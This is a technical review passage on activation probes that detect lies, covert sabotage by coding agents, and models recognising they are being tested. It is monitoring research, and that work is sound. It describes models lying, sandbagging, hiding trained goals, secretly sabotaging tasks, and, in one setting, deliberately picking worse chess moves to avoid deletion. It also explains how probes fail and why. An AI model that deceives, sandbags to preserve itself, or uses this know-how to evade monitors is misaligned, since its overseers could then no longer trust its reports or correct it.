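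These figures assume the best direction. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity that the theory required. Cross-validation, which scores each case with a probe trained on other cases, adds uncertainty. On pure noise, a test with a nominal 5% error rate found a signal 7% to 11% of the time. An earlier version, which treated five ways of splitting the same data as independent experiments, found one 22% to 37% of the time. Hai and Li corrected for this by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4.

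### Where honesty may break the assumptions

Hai and Li could measure α by counting marker words. This method does not work for lies, because the text does not show which lies left a trace in the activations. If α and s are both unknown, the AUROC cannot separate them, but the hit rate at a strict threshold can help. For example, s = 8 with α = 0.3 and s = 0.95 with α = 1 both give an AUROC of about 0.75, but at 1% false alarms the model predicts a hit rate of 30% in the first case and 8% in the second.

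The assumption about the midpoint also fits honesty badly. A lie that leaves no trace probably looks like an honest answer, not like something halfway between the two. If a share α of lies shifts the score by s and all other cases share the honest distribution, then

AUROC = αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2,

which is 0.65 for s = 8 and α = 0.3. A linear score is still the best one. That would no longer hold if different kinds of lie shifted the activations in different directions, as the evidence on sycophantic lies suggests they do.

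Texts labelled neutral may not be neutral either. Hai and Li used gender probes to score sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender. The probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. When three quarters of the neutral labels followed the stereotype, the AUROC at low purity levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. Topics that often accompany lies could have the same effect on a lie detector.

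Finally, demographic markers are words, whereas a model's belief that its own statement is false need not correspond to any word in the text. In tests of every layer of two models at low purity, the first or second layer was often the best for detecting the markers, as expected for a signal tied to vocabulary.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose the classes are balanced and a share e of test labels is wrong at random. Let A be the true AUROC. When we compare a case labelled "lie" with one labelled "honest", both labels are right with probability (1 − e)², and the first case scores higher with probability A. Both are wrong with probability e², which reverses the comparison and gives 1 − A. Otherwise the two cases belong to the same class and the probability is 1/2. Adding these up gives

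observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

With 10% label errors, a perfect detector has an observed AUROC of 0.90. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a general result that also covers unequal error rates. If a share *a* of the cases labelled "lie" are honest and a share *b* of those labelled "honest" are lies, 1 − 2*e* becomes 1 − *a* − *b*.

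Label errors reduce the hit rate far more at strict thresholds. In the example with 10% errors, a tenth of the cases labelled "honest" are really lies, and the perfect detector gives them all high scores. To keep apparent false alarms at 1%, the threshold must be so high that only a tenth of lies exceed it, so the perfect detector's measured hit rate is only 9%. Correcting the test labels would raise both figures without any change to the probe.

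Random errors in the training labels do less harm. They shrink the difference between the class averages by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, without changing its direction, so 1,000 examples with 10% errors are about as useful as 640 clean ones. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the best scoring rule stays the same if the training penalty is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a score and its negative add to a constant. The logistic penalty, which many linear probes use, is not symmetric, so it lacks this guarantee.

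The formula fails if errors depend on the case. For example, if a labeller calls every piece of role-play a lie, a probe that detects role-play will agree with the labeller's mistakes, and its observed AUROC can be higher than its true one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives guarantees for case-dependent errors, but only under further assumptions, including that the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every case. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its own dataset are wrong. If those errors were random, they would lower a perfect AUROC only to 0.993.

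### Too little data or the wrong data

A small training set gives an inaccurate direction. If the activations have d dimensions and the noise is equal in all of them, a mean-difference probe trained on n cases, half from each class, typically reaches

d′ ≈ s²/√(s² + 4d/n).

For s = 4 and 4,096 dimensions, the trained probe's signal-to-noise ratio is 1.6 with 200 training cases, 3.3 with 2,000 and 3.9 with 20,000. The extra cases don't all have to be lies, which are rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, some probes for dishonesty had only 1 to 10 dishonest training examples. Training them on 340 honest examples, instead of as many honest examples as dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the best types of probe by 0.055 on average. With 50 to 150 dishonest examples, the extra honest examples added only 0.007.

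If the AUROC stops rising as the training set grows, the activations may still contain a stronger signal. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Language models wrote the training examples, up to 590 for each probe. The instruction-following probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71 when the prompts used to generate their examples did not describe the test data, while probes trained on the test distributions reached 0.98.

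The cause was whether the training examples covered the kind of data being tested. When they did, probes typically made half of their total gain within 7 to 11 examples for all three properties. When Checkervarty left out the kind being tested, the remaining examples still gave 95% of the usual gain for high-stakes situations but only about two thirds for following instructions. Yet more data can sometimes keep helping even on a new task. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving at detecting sabotage with 153,000 training examples from 28 sources.

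In tests on lies, the main problem seems to be that probes transfer poorly from one dataset to another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on four kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter model. Linear probes trained on other data had an average AUROC of 0.47, and quadratic ones 0.42. Probes trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half. These probes used activations recorded after a follow-up question about deception, but that does not alone explain their higher score, because a probe that used the same activations and was trained on other data averaged only 0.41.

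The linear probe's AUROC was about 0.13 on lies in which the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Low purity, curvature, too little data and random label errors all pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. A result far below 0.5 on a large test set suggests that the probe has picked up a strong signal but with the sign reversed.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Gemma 2 9B learned a simple game in which it reported a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had 1.000 on the same activations.

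The second probe's training data included conversations with rivals and was also about twice as large, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of mixing in those conversations. The prompt also stated the bit, and the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Still, an AUROC near zero did not mean that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

### What activations add to the text

A fixed model computes its activations from its input. Let O be everything the model has received, including its own earlier output, A an activation, and Y the property to be detected. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calls the following result an information ceiling:

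I(Y; A | O) = 0.

A provides no information about Y beyond what O already provides, because A is a function of O and any rule that uses A is therefore also a rule that uses O. An ideal observer with the full text could match any probe.

Real observers have limited data and computing power, and a text classifier might have to repeat much of the model's processing to match a probe. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) outperformed language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

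Text monitors often lack part of the input too. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps, at a 1% false-alarm rate, than a strong language model that read the transcript. But the transcript left out the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and its reasoning. The system prompt can affect activations, so the probe may have done better partly because it had more information.

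Probes may not outperform tools that use only a model's outputs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, tools that used only the models' outputs beat tools that used their internals. It also describes a direct measure of a probe's contribution, the black-to-white boost, which is how much a monitor improves when it receives the probe's scores as well as the text.

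The argument changes when the observer does not know the weights. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", one truthfully and the other as a lie, and each is equally likely to be the author. The text alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. The activations can differ because the weights differ, so they can provide up to one bit of information that is not in the text. *Telling FIBS* created such a pair by fine-tuning. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe that combined many layers and tokens separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

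An observer can learn about unknown weights by questioning the model as well as by reading its activations. Across eight models with hidden goals, the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking a follow-up question and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

Questioning a model also has limits. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that an observer who sees only outputs cannot reliably estimate a model's risk in use if the trigger for bad behaviour is too rare in the tests. For example, if the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. Srivastava also derives how many samples a probe needs to estimate the risk. But the probe is allowed samples from actual use and the outside observer is not,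 so comparing them does not show how much access to activations helps by itself.

### Which test moves which limit

Checking the test labels should come first, because wrong labels distort every later comparison. A new probe, trained on half of the target data and tested on the other half, then shows whether the old direction caused the poor result. If the new probe also does badly, the remaining possible causes are too little data, a nonlinear representation, low purity and weak separation. More test cases make the AUROC estimate more precise but do not raise it.

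None of the four tests in the table below raises an AUROC limited by low purity or weak separation. If scoring only selected passages raises the AUROC, purity was probably the limit. If it does not, a different layer or set of tokens may have a larger s.

| Limit | More training data of the same kind | Nonlinear probe | Cleaner test labels | Probe trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test labels | No gain | No gain | **Gain** | No gain, unless it learns the errors |
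| Wrong direction | Usually little gain | Usually little gain | No gain | **Large gain** |
| Too few training examples | **Gain** | Usually a loss | No gain | Gain only with enough target data |
| Curved or other nonlinear representation | No gain | **Possible gain** | No gain | No gain if the probe is linear |
| Evidence in only some texts | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Weak separation | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |

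## Lie detection

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported some of the best early results for linear probes as lie detectors. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two datasets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

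This section converts AUROC to d′ with the equal-variance formula to put different experiments on one scale. The conversion is only a rough guide. An AUROC of 0.96 becomes a d′ of 2.5, and 0.999 becomes 4.4.

### Honest answers and ordinary chat

A detector with a d′ of 2.5 would catch only 56% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 95% to 99% takes a d′ of 4.0 to 4.7. The two results are compatible because the AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the evaluation datasets, while the false-alarm threshold is set on unrelated chats.

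Suppose the lowest AUROC and the lowest hit rate came from the same dataset, and all scores had a standard deviation of 1. With the mean score for ordinary chat set to 0, the mean is 4.0 for deceptive responses and 1.5 for the dataset's honest responses. A threshold of 2.33 produces false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, but 20% of the dataset's honest responses also exceed it. Reducing that 20% to 1% would require a threshold of 3.8, which only 56% of the deceptive responses exceed.

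The 20% might be acceptable in a product where such situations are rare. But a high hit rate against unrelated chat is weak evidence that a probe detects lying, because a probe that only detected talk of insider trading would also tell those responses apart from recipes and holiday plans.

### Lies unlike the training data

The same role-play training data worked less well for Yoo and Skapars, who used a smaller model and three of the same test datasets. Their probe trained on it had a d′ of 0.8 on insider-trading reports, 1.6 on a second insider-trading dataset and 0.4 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new data had d′ values of 2.2, 2.3 and 1.6 on the same datasets.

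One result suggests why the original probe missed so much. Yoo and Skapars ranked the principal components by how heavily a probe trained on the new data relied on them, kept the top ones, and learned their weights from role-play. The resulting probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component may rise with deception in role-play but fall with it in sandbagging. Although it is informative in both datasets, a probe that learns its weight from one will give it the wrong sign for the other.

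Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains several kinds of lie told by open models. Existing detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another. Its 2026 successor, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on data that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows the results for linear probes at the deeper of two layers in Mistral Small 3.1. The probes in the right-hand column used activations recorded after a follow-up question.

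| What the model lies about | d′, trained on other data | d′, trained on half of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is, for example, a human or an AI | 1.4 | over 3.6 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.2 | over 3.6 |
| The answer to a dangerous question | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | −1.6 | 2.3 |

At its default threshold, the probe trained on other data flagged 99% of the model's lies about what it was but almost none of its denials of dangerous knowledge. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together did not give the best result on any of the four datasets.

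The right-hand column estimates the ceiling for linear probes. It is an optimistic measure of how well honesty can be read, because a probe trained on half of a dataset can use anything that distinguishes the lies in it, including their wording. The ceiling also depends on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, the corresponding d′ values were 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.1.

A more flexible detector may have the same trouble. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to detect lies, rather than training probes on their activations. They collected the lies in 12 settings. In many, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. In a chess setting, they told the model it would be deleted if its rating passed 1,200, and it picked the worse of two moves.

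They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about such transcripts, using about 5,000 examples at a time. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 (d′ from 0.4 to 2.3). On other kinds, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 (d′ of 0.7 to 1.0), barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not improve detection of new kinds. A detector trained on one form of feigned inability worked well on deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

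The labels were also hard to get right. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case. Random errors in the revised labels are unlikely to explain the poor transfer. By the label-error formula, a 5% error rate would limit even a perfect detector to an observed AUROC of 0.95, and the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lies. Systematic errors are a bigger worry because a detector can learn their pattern.

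Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the "lies" they studied may not have been lies. In one setting, the model chose the multiple-choice option marked with a star and gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. If the part of the model's processing that produced the explanation had no access to the star's influence, the explanation was a mistake, and there was no hidden knowledge to detect. Sycophantic answers may be reflexes, and a model playing a company spokesperson may have different beliefs in that role. In those cases, a detector could score well on familiar data by recognising agreement or a change of role.

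*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 (a d′ of 4.1) on clean data, but collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, their average AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979 to 0.983 (a d′ of 2.9 to 3.0).

Fisher's formula may explain this. If all the training texts have the same style, style adds nothing to the covariance matrix Σ, so the formula doesn't tilt the probe away from it. Varied training texts add style variance to Σ, and the formula then tilts the probe to reduce its effect. In the earlier example of a nuisance that overlapped with the signal, tilting raised d′ from 2.2 to 3.5.

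Lies that developers have trained into a model are also hard to detect. *Did you lie?* tested four detectors on 31 open models that lied because of their prompts, and on 13 models trained to hide something, whose written reasoning confirmed what they believed. Prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. For the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. If the thresholds were well placed, d′ fell from about 2 to between 0 and 0.8.

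The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which gave this detector an advantage.

### Probes that track another property

A probe may do well because it tracks something that usually accompanies honesty. The next table gives role-play results from von Klinski and colleagues for Llama 3.3 70B, with the original prompts and with true and false answers that both follow the same character's prompt. The last column gives results from their obedience test, in which only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed the probes in the first two rows.

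| Probe's training data | d′, original prompts | d′, same character's prompt | d′, true answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 1.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Role-play scenarios | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 1.8 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 1.9 | 1.8 | −2.6 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.8 | 1.7 | −1.8 |
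| Statements in a chat, plus instructions to answer falsely | 2.9 | 2.8 | over 4.6 |

The last row shows the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data includes yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The researchers wrote both possible answers into the transcript and labelled each by whether it was correct. On these examples the false answer follows the instruction, and the model assigned it more than 99% of the probability shared between the two answers. A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would therefore misclassify all of these examples. The training data also covers one more topic than the data in the row above, so the extra questions may not account for the whole improvement.

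Obedience may also explain the strangest result in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, which involves lies where a model denies knowing how to do something dangerous. Such denials are close to what safety training teaches, so a probe that tracked approved behaviour would score these lies as honest, and d′ would be negative.

Passing a few tests for confounds does not rule out other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe that used "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 (a d′ of −1.3) when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

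Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows why more data of the same kind cannot establish what a probe tracks. In conversations with allies, the labels for truth and for the expected answer are identical, so training on either set produces the same probe. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so that probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1, whatever the activations contain. Its AUROC with rivals was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer.

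The probe trained on both kinds of conversation must have read the true bit itself to achieve its perfect AUROC, because no weighted sum of the expected answer and the listener's role gives that bit in all four combinations.

Retraining a probe for each condition can create a similar problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one set of instructions, a probe retrained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals (d′ = −2.0), while a probe trained earlier under different instructions had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same activations (d′ = 3.1). Both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies. Someone who saw only the retrained probe's results might have concluded that the new instructions had changed how the model represented the truth.

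### Follow-up questions and contrast scores

A lie may affect only a few tokens of a long answer, and a researcher may not know which ones. One solution is to add a follow-up question after the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and write the reply on the model's behalf. If the earlier answer was a lie, the reply "Yes" is false. This reply is short, appears in a known place, and has the same form whether the original lie was about chemistry or a stock trade.

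A contrast score is the difference between the probe scores of two copies of the transcript, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Let k be the amount by which a false reply raises a copy's probe score, and n the effect of shared features such as topic, style and length. Let e₁ and e₂ be the remaining noise in each copy.

| Earlier answer | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast score |
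|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | n + k + e₁ | n + e₂ | k + e₁ − e₂ |
| Honest | n + e₁ | n + k + e₂ | −k + e₁ − e₂ |

The shared nuisance n cancels, and the class averages are now 2k apart instead of k. Suppose the total noise in each score has variance σ² and the noise in the two copies has a correlation of r. The contrast score then has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), so subtraction multiplies d′ by

2/√(2(1 − r)) = √(2/(1 − r)).

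Subtracting the reading of one copy from that of the other cancels some of their shared noise and strengthens the signal, because a lie shifts the two readings in opposite directions. If the noise in the two readings has a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doubles d′ compared with a single reading. With a correlation of 0.9, d′ becomes 4.5 times as large. If a lie shifted both readings in the same direction, averaging them at that correlation would raise d′ by only 3%.

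Subtraction would also remove any direct trace of the original lie that raised both scores equally, along with the nuisance. It cannot remove a confound that depends on the reply. For example, if the prompt tells a model to lie and never admit it, "Yes" obeys the prompt and "No" disobeys it, so the contrast score of a probe that partly tracks obedience will depend on obedience too. A follow-up question does not guarantee good transfer either. The follow-up probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, which used only the reply "No", did worse than chance on average.

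### Sabotage by coding agents

*Telling FIBS*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in October 2026, provides the strongest evidence that lie detectors can transfer. Its dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the final reply contains a knowing falsehood. The researchers used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript so that they did not have to guess at a model's beliefs.

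About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question. A typical source combines an honest or dishonest answer with the question "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No", in all four combinations. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so a probe can't learn the label from either the reply or the earlier answer alone. This avoids the kind of perfect overlap that Jayabahu describes. The researchers balanced the dataset by label and controlled for transcript length.

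One of the main tests, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and, in half the runs, secret instructions to do something harmful. The study used 14 scenarios and 700 runs for each of nine models. After every step, it added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast score. The best AUROC was 0.987, a d′ of 3.1. On BashArena, a larger set of tasks, it was 0.980, a d′ of 2.9. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976, both a d′ of 2.8.

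The choice of negatives makes this test harder than a comparison with ordinary chat. Every step from the start of the sabotage onwards is a positive. The negatives include all steps of the honest runs and the steps of the sabotage runs before the sabotage began. Those early steps come after the same secret instructions, so a probe that only detected the instructions would raise false alarms on them. The strength of this check depends on how many early steps there are.

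Still, all the sabotage in these tests was done on instruction, so the results may not carry over to a model that sabotages without being told to.

Larger models were easier to monitor. The design of the probe mattered most in Kimi K3, a large model, where averaging linear probes from six layers gave an AUROC of 0.89. Two designs that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98, raising d′ from 1.7 to 2.9. In the other large models, the four designs differed by at most 0.05 in AUROC.

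On SHADE-Arena, the wording of the follow-up question hardly mattered for large models, but it changed AUROC by up to 0.33 for the smallest one. On BashArena, which has longer runs, the general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" This question assumes the person running the monitor already knows what to look for.

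*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) found that earlier probes gave text monitors a weak but encouraging boost. *Telling FIBS* ran a different test, comparing probes with text monitors. Whether a probe outperforms a monitor doesn't determine whether adding the probe would improve the monitor.

### Identical denials, one true and one false

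*Telling FIBS* also tested probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations in answers about AI safety. When two models made the same denial, one falsely and one truthfully, the probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, equivalent to a d′ of 3.6. At a threshold chosen on other data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

Comparing two models introduces a confound, because their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a severe case, in which detectors using text embeddings had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

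The probes in *Telling FIBS* are less exposed to this problem. Their training labels did not depend on which model was speaking, and the contrast score removes any constant difference between two models' scores. The study also compared a model's denials about its real goal with the same model's denials about goals it did not have. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.8 to 3.9. However, the questions about real and absent goals are on different subjects, which could also affect the scores. Strong results in both kinds of comparison make it less likely that either confound explains all of them.

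Two of the other models hid their knowledge of the user's gender, and the probe detected their lies with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. The eighth model was trained to underperform in mathematics, and the probe detected its denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, a d′ of 0.5. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied it. When they put an example of the bad mathematics in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also made the probe's task easier, because the denial now contradicted something in the transcript, as the falsehoods in the probe's training data did.

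The same question about belief arises with a model trained to secretly promote a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. During training, the researchers had kept its behaviour with free users close to the original model's, so it may have had no goal to hide in those conversations. This evidence about the model's behaviour does not depend on the probe. Without such evidence, one could excuse any detector's failure by saying that the missed lie was not really a lie.

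Probes also detected lies that nobody had deliberately trained a model to tell. The researchers asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and kept only the answers that were clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, which corresponds to a d′ of at least 2.9. Leaving out the unclear answers probably made the task easier.

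In another test, they kept only questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it change its answer. One of the more complex probes had an AUROC close to 1 on every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion parameters. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question also gave an AUROC close to 1, so in these models the information was also available at the output.

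### Weak signal, shifted noise or a changed target

A lie detector can fail on new data because lies barely shift the activations there, because other variation along its direction has grown, or because the direction does not measure lying in the new setting. If the signal is weak, a probe retrained on the new data will also do badly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a weak signal could explain the failure on wrong answers to dangerous questions, where retraining gave a d′ of 1.3 in Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. In most of the other tests with retraining, the new probe did far better than the old one, so a weak signal cannot be the main cause there.

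The sign of d′ helps distinguish between the other two explanations, because extra noise can push d′ towards zero but never below it. d′ was negative for the false denials of dangerous knowledge, the role-play answers placed after the same prompt, and the conversations with rivals. These failures therefore involve a changed target. Either lies shifted the activations differently in the new data, or the probe had been measuring obedience or some other property from the start.

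The style changes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* look more like a shift in the noise, because probes trained on some styles also worked on others. A style that shifted the scores of lies and honest answers equally would leave AUROC unchanged but could still make a fixed threshold unreliable. If the average score of honest text rose by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce 9%.

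A changed target explains more of the severe failures than weak signal or extra noise does. Combining more tokens reduces independent noise, but it makes a reversed score worse. For example, averaging ten independent readings with a d′ of −0.7 gives a d′ of −2.2. Training data that separates lying from obedience, likelihood and role is more likely to work. The results of von Klinski and colleagues and of *Telling FIBS* support this, although *Telling FIBS* also used much more data and more complex probes.

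It is harder to tell whether the signal shrank or the noise grew in the results of Hopkins and colleagues. The detector's d′ fell from 2.3 for familiar lies to between 0.7 and 1.0 for lies of a new kind. If both kinds moved the detector's score equally far, the noise would have to be 2.4 to 3.1 times as large for the new kind. A smaller shift with the same noise would give the same AUROC. Reporting the mean and standard deviation of the scores for lies and for honest answers, separately for each kind of lie, would show which had happened.

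## Detecting that a model knows it is being tested

Test prompts differ from real ones in many ways unrelated to what a model believes. Tests contain multiple-choice questions, tidy word problems and staged dilemmas, while real users ramble and leave things out. A probe could use any of these differences to separate test prompts from real ones. Lie detectors face confounds as well, but a researcher can check whether a model knows a fact by asking about it neutrally, which is much harder to do for whether a model thinks it is in a test.

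The available labels also describe the wrong property. Researchers know which prompts come from tests because they collected the prompts, but not which ones the model takes for tests. A model may mistake a realistic test for ordinary use, or a student's homework question for a benchmark item. If a model misjudged a random 20% of prompts, then by the label-error formula a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 when scored against the prompts' true sources. A probe that detected only the sources could reach 1.00.

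### The standard probe

Several later studies copied the probe that Nguyen and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B. Its paired "yes" and "no" training texts have the same layout, so it could not learn from them how tests and real prompts differ in layout.

The data used to check the probe is less clean. It consists of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half typical of tests and half typical of real use. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.816, a d′ of 1.3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the equal-variance model gives a hit rate of only 15%. Even this is slightly optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same prompts. But the probe was picking up more than prompt length or the number of special characters, since classifiers that used only those features had AUROCs of 0.584 and 0.598. A random direction had an AUROC of 0.517.

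The probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in four collections of deception tests as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that many safety tests may already look artificial to models. However, the probe also scored real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems as test-like. In some of the collections, scripted conversations with deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like than honest ones, so a lie detector trained on such conversations might partly be detecting how artificial they are.

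### Does awareness grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reported a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies awareness by the same factor. If this held generally, developers could forecast how well future models would recognise tests.

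The study measured awareness by how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2 counted as much as one of 0.8. But a score below 0.5 suggests that the direction tracks something different in the new data, as it did for some lie detectors. Deeper models also had more chances at a high score because they have more layers. The main analysis left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that their training data may have included benchmarks.

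In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Family | Parameters, billions | Best AUROC, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
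| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

With 400 test prompts, the standard error of each AUROC is at most about 0.03, so the decline across Gemma 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Manek also looked for signs that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts and found none. The results rule out a power law that holds for every family, but there could still be a trend among the original 15 models, none of which Manek tested.

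In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal was generally strongest in a late layer in the smaller models and in an earlier layer in the largest. In the two largest Qwen models, it peaked in the first few layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. Wording or layout seems at least as likely to explain such an early signal, because the activation has passed through so few attention blocks. Hai and Li's probes for demographic words also often worked best in the first or second layer.

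### Crossing format with context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how much a probe depends on layout by varying format separately from context, meaning whether a prompt came from a test or a real user. The test prompts in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks of exam questions and maths problems. The real prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, chosen to match the benchmark prompts in length.

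The other two combinations took more work. For real requests in benchmark format, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in free form, Devbunova used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for conversational reasoning.

Devbunova then trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary probe's training data contained only benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, so format and context always varied together. The paired probe's training data contained all four groups. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests at one of the later layers.

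| Context | Format | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use | Free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe tracked the prompt's format. Among prompts in benchmark format, its d′ for telling tests from real requests was only 0.7, but rewriting real requests as benchmark questions shifted its scores by the equivalent of more than 4.8 standard deviations. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Small layout details also mattered. The rewriting model had at first filled in answers to some of the questions, and removing these answers raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

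This result applies most directly to probes trained on benchmark and chat prompts. Nguyen and colleagues' training pairs do not have the layout confound, but their test prompts may. If those prompts differ in layout, any direction sensitive to layout would do better than chance on them.

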